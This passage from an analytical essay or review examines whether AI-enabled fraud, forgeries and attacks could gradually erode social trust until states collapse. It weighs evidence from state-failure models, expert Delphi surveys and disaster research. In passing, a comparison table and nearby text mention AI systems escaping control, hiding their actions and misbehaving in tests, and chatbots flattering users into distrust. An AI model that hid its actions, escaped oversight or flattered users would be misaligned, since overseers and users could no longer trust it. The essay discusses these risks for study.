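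A loss of trust can cause the same kind of cascade in a sound institution. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run. If enough customers believe a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make it fail. A forged video of a bank's chief executive might start such a run even if most customers doubt the video, because each has to worry that the others will withdraw their money. Governments have used deposit insurance to prevent runs for decades. It repays customers if the bank fails, so they have little reason to rush to withdraw their money even if they distrust the bank.

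Spare capacity can also stop one failure from causing others. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to AI. Perrow argued that in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other, minor failures can interact in ways nobody foresaw, even when each part seems to work as intended. The parts of the invented hospital depended less closely on each other because its staff could work on paper, which kept the failure inside one hospital. An efficiency programme that removed the paper forms and the spare staff would make the next attack more dangerous, even if trust stayed the same.

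### Warning signs before a tipping point

A society may reach a threshold without any visible change in its averages, so another warning sign would be useful. Ecologists and climate scientists look at how quickly a system recovers from small disturbances. Near some tipping points, the forces that normally return the system to its usual state weaken, so it recovers more slowly. Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed the evidence for this "critical slowing down" in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009).

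Slower recovery shows up in ordinary measurements. Suppose a share *k* of any disturbance remains a week later, while new random disturbances keep arriving. Each week's value then has a correlation of *k* with the previous week's, and the variance (a measure of how widely the values fluctuate) is proportional to 1/(1 − *k*²). If *k* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples, even though the disturbances are no bigger. Someone who knows nothing about the causes can therefore look for fluctuations that grow larger and last longer.

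The method has worked in at least one whole ecosystem. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison, as they report in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011). Warning signals appeared more than a year before the lake's food web had finished changing.

Societies are much harder to monitor. Researchers can sample a lake every day, but most surveys of trust take place once a year or less. With 15 annual surveys and a true *k* of 0.5, an estimate of *k* would typically be wrong by about 0.2, so a moderate rise would be hard to distinguish from chance. Trust may also fluctuate more because elections have become more bitter or a pollster has changed a question. Researchers have no untouched neighbouring society to use for comparison. A large enough shock can also cause a collapse without any gradual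 approach to a threshold. Finally, people react to warnings, so a minister who announced that public confidence was close to a tipping point might start the bank run she wanted to prevent.

Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still don't know which warning signals are right for a society. Recovery times after attacks may be more useful than surveys. For example, a health service could record how many weeks it takes after a wave of forged messages for patients to respond to genuine reminders as often as they used to. If that takes two weeks after the first wave, four after the third and nine after the sixth, the service has good reason to worry, even if the response rate returns to normal each time.

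### Whether societies repair the damage in time

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis depends on damage accumulating faster than people repair it. Jedlička argues that she makes this too easy by including only feedback that reinforces the harm. In her scenario, and in that of Kulveit and colleagues, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He finds it implausible that people would fail to reflect on what was happening and organise against it. Many historical examples support him, as do the court rulings against SyRI and South Korea's online identity rule.

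His criticism is stronger against the scenario than against the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh asks how to tell that negative feedback, which counteracts a disturbance, can "no longer contain an escalating process", and her zigzag line includes recoveries. But she does not explain why the recoveries become weaker, and in her account of 2040 no protest movement, court or election corrects anything.

Opposition to AI could slow the accumulation of harm, or it could become another source of conflict. Jedlička, who does not claim that opposition guarantees safety, expects movements for and against AI to provoke each other. He also thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could disrupt society before such AI exists. His historical examples show that people respond to new technologies, but the argument depends on how fast they repair the damage, which the examples do not show.

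Evidence on recovery is mixed. Trust in government rebounded quickly in countries such as Norway and Iceland, but the Australian study of repeated disasters found that people's mental health suffered more each time. Each pattern may hold for a different kind of damage. A government can buy new servers within months and hire more staff within a year or two, but spending can't restore its reputation for telling the truth.

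People also adapt, which can leave them better protected. The response team with 19 unresolved incidents may persuade its government to double the team's capacity, and a bank may start delaying large transfers to new accounts after a fraud. Attackers adapt too, so a defence that works this year may not work next year. The accumulative hypothesis would be most convincing where attackers improve quickly and defenders slowly, for example in poor countries or small public bodies that can't afford specialists.

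### What has predicted state failure

In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) identified 141 episodes of political instability between 1955 and 2003 in countries with more than half a million people. They counted civil wars, mass killings by governments, sudden turns from democracy to authoritarian rule, and collapses of central authority such as Somalia's in the early 1990s.

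To find out how these countries had differed beforehand, they used a method that medical researchers use to study rare diseases. They took 117 outbreaks of instability for which they had good data, matched each with three countries in the same region that stayed stable around the same time, and compared conditions two years before the outbreak. A model with only four variables distinguished the two groups with more than 80 per cent accuracy.

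The strongest predictor was the type of political regime, which mattered more than economic conditions, population or geography. The Journalist's Resource also lists infant mortality and conflict in neighbouring countries as predictors, and the remaining one was state discrimination against minority groups. Partial democracies with factionalism were especially at risk. In these countries, rival groups compete for control of the state but treat politics as a winner-takes-all fight.

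None of the four variables measures trust. This is only moderate evidence against the idea that a good explanation of state failure must include distrust. Most countries had no comparable surveys of trust for most of the period, so a worldwide model that starts in 1955 could hardly include it. Factionalism may also capture some distrust, because a party that expects its rivals never to give up power has little reason to accept defeat. If so, distrust between political camps may matter most, and a general suspicion of phone calls and videos may matter much less.

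The study also contains some evidence on whether damage accumulates. Of the 141 episodes, 71 combined several kinds of instability that overlapped or followed closely on one another, as when a coup led to a civil war, so one crisis often leads to others in the short term. But Goldstone and colleagues also tested whether earlier instability made a later outbreak more likely, and found no evidence that it did. This suggests that states can recover fully, although the test included only countries that had already been stable for some years, and so left out those that never recovered. The test also concerned wars and coups, and low-intensity attacks might work differently.

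Even a good model gives many false alarms, because state failure is rare. Instability began in only 1.9 per cent of the years that Goldstone and colleagues observed, counting each country separately. In 1,000 such country-years, a model with 80 per cent accuracy would flag about 15 of the 19 that preceded an outbreak, but also 196 of the 981 that did not, so only about one warning in fourteen would be right. Accuracy may also decline as the world changes. *The Future is a Moving Target*, a later reassessment, found that the model's predictive power varied substantially over time and peaked between 1995 and 2004. A model trained on the Cold War and its aftermath may therefore be of little use for forecasting instability in states under constant attack by AI.

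### Whether a collapse would be permanent

Past collapses count against the existential form of the hypothesis. Civilisations have fallen many times, but people survived and other states eventually took their place. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected than any earlier civilisation, so a collapse in one region could quickly become global. She points to COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide.

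The reply is convincing about how far a collapse could spread. It also implies that recovery would be harder, since countries that all failed at once could not get the outside help that Greece got. But connections also spread remedies. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers shared the virus's genetic sequence within weeks, and several companies had vaccines within a year.

The reply does not show that a global collapse would be permanent. Survivors would still have books, tools, farmland and the knowledge that electricity grids are possible, and rebuilding might take them a century without destroying humanity's potential. To make the loss permanent, something would have to prevent recovery indefinitely. Bales offers a better candidate than disorder, a dictatorship that uses AI for surveillance and armed force and therefore never has to give up power. Such a regime might come to power because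 a frightened, divided public wanted order. Distrust would then lead to an existential catastrophe through excessive state control following a period of disorder, and this would require further assumptions about whether AI can keep a regime in power forever.

Kasirzadeh's reply therefore answers the objection if the outcome only has to be a catastrophe, such as the collapse of government across a continent, but not if it has to be irreversible.

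### What would count against the hypothesis

Another objection is that the hypothesis is too complex to use, because nobody can track how thousands of small disruptions combine. Kasirzadeh answers that its complexity is an advantage, since the real world is complex too. She proposes that separate bodies monitor sectors such as finance and energy and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She also proposes that researchers simulate how the harms interact.

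Her proposals are sensible, but they do not yet answer the objection. A realistic description is useful for prevention only if people can learn from it what to look for, and she leaves open where the thresholds lie, how long the process takes and which signals would precede collapse. Because she also allows for temporary recoveries, almost any observation fits her account, whether trust falls or rises. Simulations alone would not solve this problem, since a programmer can make the simulated society collapse or recover by changing the assumed speed of repair.

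Slow harms are also easy to miss, so a lack of alarming evidence offers only limited reassurance. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) calls this problem "trajectory neglect" and gives three reasons for it. A gradual harm has no dramatic moment that attracts attention. Its causes are hard to separate, because people already have their own beliefs and problems. It is also hard to measure, because researchers must choose which outcome to follow, for how long and compared with what.

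Li and colleagues study everyday use of AI, mainly chatbots, rather than attacks. In one of their imagined examples, a person repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that others cannot be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and acceptable, but together they may make it harder for the person to consider another view. The evidence they cite is mixed. In a three-week study, flattering chatbots affected how satisfied people were with their real social lives, but a four-week experiment that assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use found no significant effects from those assignments. If such effects are real, AI could weaken people's trust in each other without any attacker.

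Their three reasons apply only partly to attacks. A fraud or break-in is a distinct event that someone can report, so attacks attract more attention than a slow change in a user's outlook. But people can miss the total effect of many attacks, and there the problems of cause and measurement are just as serious. Li and colleagues add that these difficulties are not evidence that a risk is absent. The hypothesis still needs predictions that could turn out wrong, because the difficulties are not evidence for it either.

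One such prediction is that communities that have suffered more low-intensity attacks should cope worse with a later, unrelated shock. Researchers could take several hundred towns in the path of the same storm and count the frauds and public-service attacks in each over the previous five years. They could then compare how many residents followed the evacuation order and how soon services returned, adjusting for income, age, earlier levels of trust and storm damage. If the heavily attacked towns did as well as the others across several storms, this would be strong evidence against the hypothesis at the scale of towns. If they did worse, this would support the claim that damage accumulates, but would not show whether it can cause a state to collapse.

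A second test would be to follow the same communities over time. If attacks became more frequent for ten years while recovery times stayed the same or became shorter, people would be repairing and adapting faster than the damage accumulated. Researchers would have to state in advance how much recovery must slow, and by what date, to support the hypothesis. Otherwise its defenders could always reply that the threshold has not been reached yet.

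## How the slow pathway compares with sudden catastrophes

Governments have to decide how much to spend on countering the erosion of trust long before anyone has decades of data on recovery, and the same money could go towards dangers that would arrive much faster. Three that often come up in discussions of AI are a pandemic that someone starts with AI's help, a large attack on power grids or other infrastructure, and a takeover by AI systems that escape human control.

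The table compares these with the slow pathway. The entries are rough judgements, and every scenario has milder and worse versions.

| | Erosion of trust | AI-assisted pandemic | Large infrastructure attack | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability needed | Today's tools | Expert-level help with laboratory work | Long, skilled intrusions into many systems | Ability to outmanoeuvre governments |
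| Number of steps | Five, mostly matters of degree | Three before it spreads: obtain, produce and release a pathogen | Three: break in, stay hidden, do damage that outlasts repairs | Six premises in one well-known analysis |
| Speed | Years or decades | Weeks to months | Hours to weeks | Unknown |
| Warning | Plentiful but ambiguous | Unexplained first cases | Little, unless someone finds the intruder | Perhaps misbehaviour in tests |
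| Attribution | Many attackers, mixed with other causes | Slow and open to dispute | Slow and open to dispute | Difficult if the system hides its actions |
| Reversibility | Partial and often slow | Society probably recovers, the dead do not | Usually repairable | Possibly none |
| Quality of evidence | Fair for early steps, weak for the last | Many natural pandemics, few attempted attacks | Real attacks with limited damage | Theory, laboratory tests and some incidents |

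The slow pathway requires the least help from AI. A pandemic attack has so far required skills that few malicious people have. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993, but it used a vaccine strain and apparently nobody fell ill. AI would contribute to such an attack mainly by supplying the missing expertise, whereas the forged tax notice in the invented country requires none.

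The slow pathway's long chain of steps does not by itself make it less likely than the sudden catastrophes, because the argument for an AI takeover also has many steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided that argument into six premises and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5 per cent by 2070. He later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. The last step of the pandemic scenario is better supported by evidence than that of a takeover or the slow pathway, because contagious viruses have spread between countries and killed people many times.

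Attribution is difficult in most of the scenarios, but for different reasons. After someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and senators in 2001, killing five people, the FBI took almost seven years to name a culprit. With the slow pathway, investigators could identify every fraudster and still not know how much the frauds had reduced trust.

Societies can recover from some sudden catastrophes. A takeover might be permanent, but engineers can repair a power grid, and most pandemics leave most people alive.

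### Losing influence without attacks

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slow pathway that is easy to confuse with the erosion of trust. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to give people what they want, even if no AI system seeks power and nobody attacks anyone.

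Suppose the invented country once raised most of its taxes from wages and now raises most of them from a few companies that run on AI. A strike that used to cost the government a tenth of its revenue now costs it almost nothing. The companies also have more money for lobbying, which they use to get laws that let them automate further. Saeri and colleagues discuss a similar argument that AI weakens the power people have through voting, consumer choice and withholding their labour.

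If all hostile uses of AI stopped tomorrow, the erosion of trust would lose its supposed cause, but disempowerment, in which people lose influence, would continue. Trust can also have opposite effects in the two cases. A public that trusts AI advisers may hand decisions to them more quickly, while a suspicious public may insist on a human judge or doctor. But distrust of officials could speed up disempowerment if citizens who think a human judge is corrupt prefer an AI one.

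### Ord's decisive event and his risk factors

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and he treats it as a single decisive event. On this view, a society that becomes more distrustful every year has not suffered an existential catastrophe.

Ord's definition nevertheless allows for slow causes, because it also counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, and a society could drift into one over decades. The decisive event would then be the moment when escape became impossible, which people might not notice at the time.

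Ord also describes conditions that raise existential risk without being existential catastrophes themselves, which he calls risk factors. His main example is war between great powers. He guessed that the total risk over the next century would be about a tenth lower if such a war were certain not to happen. Since he put the total at one in six, he attributed more than one percentage point to great-power war, far more than to asteroids, volcanoes and climate change combined.

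The same question can be asked about trust. To answer it, someone would have to estimate the total risk if trust stayed at its present level and the total risk if trust fell as far as AI-enabled attacks could plausibly push it, then subtract the first from the second. No published estimate makes this comparison.

### The two claims in numbers

The weak claim, that distrust makes other catastrophes more likely or worse, is easy to illustrate with invented numbers. Suppose a country has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of a severe shock, such as an engineered outbreak. In a trusting society, 10 per cent of such shocks become catastrophes, because most people follow advice and the authorities contain the damage. In a distrustful society, 20 per cent do. The yearly risk of catastrophe is then 0.05 per cent in the first case and 0.1 per cent in the second, and the risk over 20 years is

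1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰ ≈ 1.0%

1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰ ≈ 2.0%

The table adds what happens if better prevention halves the number of shocks.

| Yearly chance of a severe shock | 20-year risk, trusting society | 20-year risk, distrustful society |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.25% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

In this example, distrust adds one percentage point to the risk without causing any shocks. The assumed doubling is probably too high, because nobody has traced to AI a loss of trust as large as the differences between countries in the pandemic study. If attacks raised the share of shocks that become catastrophes from 10 to 12 per cent, the 20-year risk would rise from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent. Even this smaller increase could justify a lot of spending, depending on how many people a catastrophe would kill.

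The strong claim, that erosion of trust itself leads to collapse, requires every link in the chain to hold. If low-intensity attacks do become frequent, four uncertain links remain. If each has a 50 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. If someone gives the last link, from weakened cooperation to collapse, only a 5 per cent chance, the total falls to about 0.6 per cent. Two people who agree about fraud, forgeries and surveillance can therefore reach estimates that differ tenfold because they disagree about the last link.

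Evidence on the other links cannot settle that disagreement. Even if researchers proved that attacks lower trust and that low trust weakens cooperation, someone who gives the last link a 5 per cent probability could not rationally give the whole chain more than 5 per cent. This limit does not apply to the weak claim, because that claim does not depend on distrust leading to collapse. It requires only a shock from another source and a public that responds badly to it.

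### What 272 experts expected

Saeri and colleagues asked experts about 24 AI risks, some slow and others sudden. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place between September and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once for a world that takes no further precautions against AI risks and once for a world with "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective measures by governments and companies.

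The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm. This shortened version shows the top three levels for four of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harmful content | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Incitement to violence affecting thousands | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Mass radicalisation | Authoritarian takeover |
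| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | Breakdown of society, or of truth and trust worldwide | Global democratic collapse |

MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied, so financial losses alone could qualify for the top level. One expert took the threshold to be $20 billion a year and wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already exceeded it. The resulting probabilities do not measure the risk of extinction, or even of one state's collapse.

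The scale causes a further problem for the argument about trust, because a global breakdown of truth and trust counts as catastrophic even if nothing else follows. An expert who gave "loss of consensus reality" a high chance of catastrophe may therefore have meant that people will stop agreeing on facts, which is the beginning of the chain, or that civil war will break out, which is close to its end.

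On average, experts gave cyberattacks and weapons a 21.0 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, with an uncertainty range of 15.1 to 27.5 per cent. With pragmatic mitigations, their average estimate fell to 12 per cent. Neither disinformation at scale nor loss of consensus reality was among the five risks with the highest average severity. False information that AI systems spread inadvertently was in the top five, with a 12.8 per cent chance of catastrophe, but it involves no attacker.

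Experts seemed more worried about disinformation when they answered a different question. All of them, whatever their specialism, chose the three risks that concerned them most:

- 26.8 per cent chose cyberattacks and weapons.
- 22.1 per cent chose disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale.
- 21.6 per cent chose loss of consensus reality.

If everyone had picked at random, each risk would have received 12.5 per cent. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may find some risks outside their own field especially striking, or may care about harms that the severity scale does not measure.

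The study's categories are too broad and too overlapping to show whether experts consider sudden attacks more dangerous than slow ones. "Cyberattacks and weapons" includes engineered pathogens and autonomous weapons as well as an amateur hacking a hospital. The slow pathway has no category of its own and is spread across fraud, disinformation, loss of consensus reality and part of the cyberattack category. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that disinformation and the erosion of trust in institutions are linked, and that a catastrophic security failure may be easier to picture than a gradual social change. The study also covered only the following five years, a short time for a slow process.

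Average severity is not a good guide to the worst outcomes. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* calculates it as a weighted average of five levels, numbered from 1 to 5, so the step from severe to catastrophic counts no more than the step from negligible to minor. For example, competition between AI developers has the same average severity as cyberattacks and weapons, 3.49, but a lower chance of catastrophe, 16.6 per cent.

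Press coverage has made the results sound deadlier than they were. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions" and mentions the $100 billion threshold only further down. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers advise against combining the figures into an overall chance of catastrophe, because the categories overlap and the risks are not independent. If eighteen risks of 10 per cent each were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent.

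### Who was on the panel

To qualify, experts needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. People who work on a danger may know more about it, but they may also have chosen the work because they were already worried. Some experts nominated themselves through a public form. Only 20 per cent of the 826 people whom the researchers invited directly or through other participants completed the survey, and those who were less concerned may have been less willing to spend the time. Experts rated the severity only of risks they claimed to know about, so they selected themselves again for each risk.

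Forecasting tournaments cited by Saeri and colleagues gave much lower estimates, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030, but at least one of them defined catastrophe as 800 million deaths instead of one million. The gap could come from the definition, from who was asked, or from both, and the published figures do not separate the two.

The panel's expertise also covers some parts of the argument about trust better than others. Knowing how AI systems work helps in judging whether forgeries will become cheaper. It helps much less in judging whether people in a distrustful town will evacuate or whether a distrusted government will fall. Those questions are better suited to people who study disasters and states. One expert on the panel doubted that AI would add much harm from misinformation, because people already believe falsehoods from television and other established sources.

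The study also does not isolate AI's contribution. Vasco Grilo, in a comment on a forum post by Slattery (2026), *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of AI alone. He suggested that if they would hardly change, AI might just have become associated with dangers that existed anyway. This is a serious problem for estimates of the risk to trust, because trust rises and falls for many reasons besides AI.

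### Which danger to deal with first

People who prioritize sudden catastrophes usually cite their scale and permanence. Ord points out that humanity cannot learn from an existential catastrophe by trial and error, because there is no second attempt. A government that neglects fraud for five years can correct the mistake in the sixth, but it may not be able to if it neglects the risk of a takeover or an extinction-level pathogen. This argument is strongest for takeover and considerably weaker for a sudden attack on a power grid, from which a country would very probably recover.

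Part of this disagreement is moral. People who give great weight to the generations that extinction would prevent will prefer removing a tiny risk of extinction to removing a much larger risk of two million deaths, while people who care mainly about those alive now may prefer the opposite. Surveying experts could not show that either group is mistaken.

One argument for putting slow dangers first is that attacks are already happening. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, made a similar complaint about AI in general. Another argument is that safety tests work better for sudden dangers. Before releasing a model, a laboratory can check whether it helps a beginner make a pathogen or breaks into a test network. No comparable test can show how trust in banks will change after criminals use the model to send ten million letters. Each letter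 may be no more dangerous than one a person could write, so the model and its successors pass the safety tests.

Harms that are already visible may not be the ones that most need extra money. Banks, police forces and software companies have their own reasons to fight fraud, whereas nobody profits from preventing an outbreak. The neglected part of the slow pathway is the combined effect of the attacks, since a bank counts its own losses but has little reason to measure how the attacks affect people's faith in the courts.

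People focused on existential danger from AI and people focused on its present harms sometimes accuse each other of distracting the public. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one version of this accusation in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential danger made people more concerned about it but did not make them less concerned about present harms. The two causes may still compete for parliamentary time and research budgets, which are more limited than concern.

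The numbers given earlier for the weak claim support both preventing shocks and restoring trust. In the distrustful society, either halving the number of shocks or restoring trust lowers the 20-year risk from 2 to 1 per cent, and doing both lowers it to 0.5 per cent. Whichever measure comes second saves only half a percentage point, so a government should start with the cheaper one. Preventing shocks is more practical because people know more about how to do it, for example by securing laboratories and screening orders for dangerous DNA, while nobody has a reliable method for halving a nation's distrust.

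### Central control and distributed monitoring

The two kinds of danger call for different remedies. For pathogens, the aim is to keep a dangerous capability away from everyone who might misuse it, because a single failure could cause a catastrophe. This favours control at a few central points, by developers who test their models and guard them against theft and by regulators who can stop a release. Saeri and colleagues argue that for the most severe harms, the businesses and individuals who use a model would act too late or do too little.

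Central control does little against low-intensity attacks, because their tools are ordinary and already widespread. The useful information is also scattered. A hospital knows how long its patients ignored genuine reminders after a wave of forged ones, and a local council knows which letters turned out to have no human writer. Somebody has to collect and compare these observations, as Kasirzadeh proposes for separate sectors of society. One panellist in the Delphi study similarly thought that the companies that deploy AI and choose who gets access to it can do more about polluted information than the developers of general-purpose models.

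The right remedy depends on the subject, even within disinformation. *Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation* (2026) reports a survey in which 54 experts rated fake video the greatest threat in politics (6.31 out of 7) and AI-generated text the greatest threat in health (5.80). A health service that copied an electoral commission's defences might spend its money on detecting deepfakes and miss false medical advice in text.

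Saeri and colleagues warn that when many organisations share a responsibility, none of them may accept it. This is a weakness of distributed monitoring, because if forty agencies each watch for a decline in trust, each may assume that another will act on it.

The two approaches conflict most clearly over secrecy. An official who learns that a model can help design a pathogen has good reason to withhold the details, since publishing them would help an attacker. But the experiment on vaccine communication showed that vagueness lowers trust. Officials can partly solve this by publishing what kind of danger they found, what they did and who checked their work, while keeping those details secret.

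They also conflict over surveillance. To catch the rare user who wants to make a weapon, a developer may have to record millions of ordinary conversations, and a government may ask to see them. Controls that burden fewer people do less damage to trust. For instance, companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and verify the customer's identity. This screening affects a few thousand laboratories and doesn't require anyone to read private messages.

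Central control can also create power that people have reason to distrust. If only three companies are allowed to run the most capable models, those companies and the officials who license them gain great influence over everyone else. Experts in the Delphi study put the chance of catastrophic harm from the concentration of power at 18.0 per cent, or 11 per cent with mitigations. Bales thinks the concentration of power is also one way that combined harms could become existential.

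Restricting access to an AI model may also hurt defenders. A model that finds weaknesses in software is useful both to criminals and to the people who repair a small hospital's computers. Limiting it to approved customers keeps it from some criminals, but large banks will get approval more easily than rural clinics. Releasing it to everyone would solve the clinics' problem, but nobody could withdraw it later if it turned out to be useful for something worse. A government could instead pay a public service to run the restricted model for hospitals and councils.

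Some measures help against both kinds of danger. Paper forms, spare staff and tested backups limit the damage from both a small intrusion and a continental one. One expert in the Delphi study compared cyberattacks by AI agents to earthquakes, which nobody can prevent but which do less damage where people build for them. Independent investigators who are ready before an incident can help trace a pathogen or settle whether a video is real. These measures should be funded before those that improve one problem by worsening another.

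### When a sudden disaster starts the slow pathway

A sudden disaster is a shock that a society has to absorb, whether its people are trusting or distrustful. A disaster can also make a society distrustful, even if relatively few people die in it.

Suppose somebody uses AI to make a pathogen that kills three hundred people in the invented country before doctors contain it. Investigators need two years to identify the source. In the meantime, some people blame a foreign state and others a government laboratory, and forged documents support both theories. Parliament requires AI companies to hand over suspicious conversations. The outbreak ends within weeks, but the loop of surveillance and resistance may continue for years.

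There is fairly good evidence that epidemics can cause a lasting loss of trust in government. *The Political Scar of Epidemics* (Aksoy, Eichengreen and Saka, 2020) used surveys from about 140 countries and found that people who had lived through a severe epidemic between the ages of 18 and 25 had less confidence in their government and its elections later in life. Confidence was roughly five to seven percentage points lower among the most exposed people than among those with no exposure, and the gap was larger where the government had been weak at the time of the epidemic. The study covered natural epidemics from before COVID-19, so it provides no direct evidence about AI, but a deliberate outbreak would probably give people more reason to blame someone.

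Governments sometimes gain trust during an emergency, as many did in March 2020, and those that respond competently may keep some of it. The weak-government result suggests that people judge the government's response as well as the event.

In the earlier numerical example, this feedback makes little difference if only severe shocks can start it. At 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of two or more in 20 years is about 0.45 per cent, so a society would rarely face a second shock while still distrustful from the first. Smaller disasters are much more frequent, and they can also start disputes that outlast them. In April 2025 a power failure cut off almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal for much of a day. Rumours of a cyberattack spread before power returned, although investigators later traced the failure to voltage problems in the grid. Such rumours take weeks to become settled opinion, and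 an operator can prevent this by explaining the failure quickly and showing the data to outsiders.
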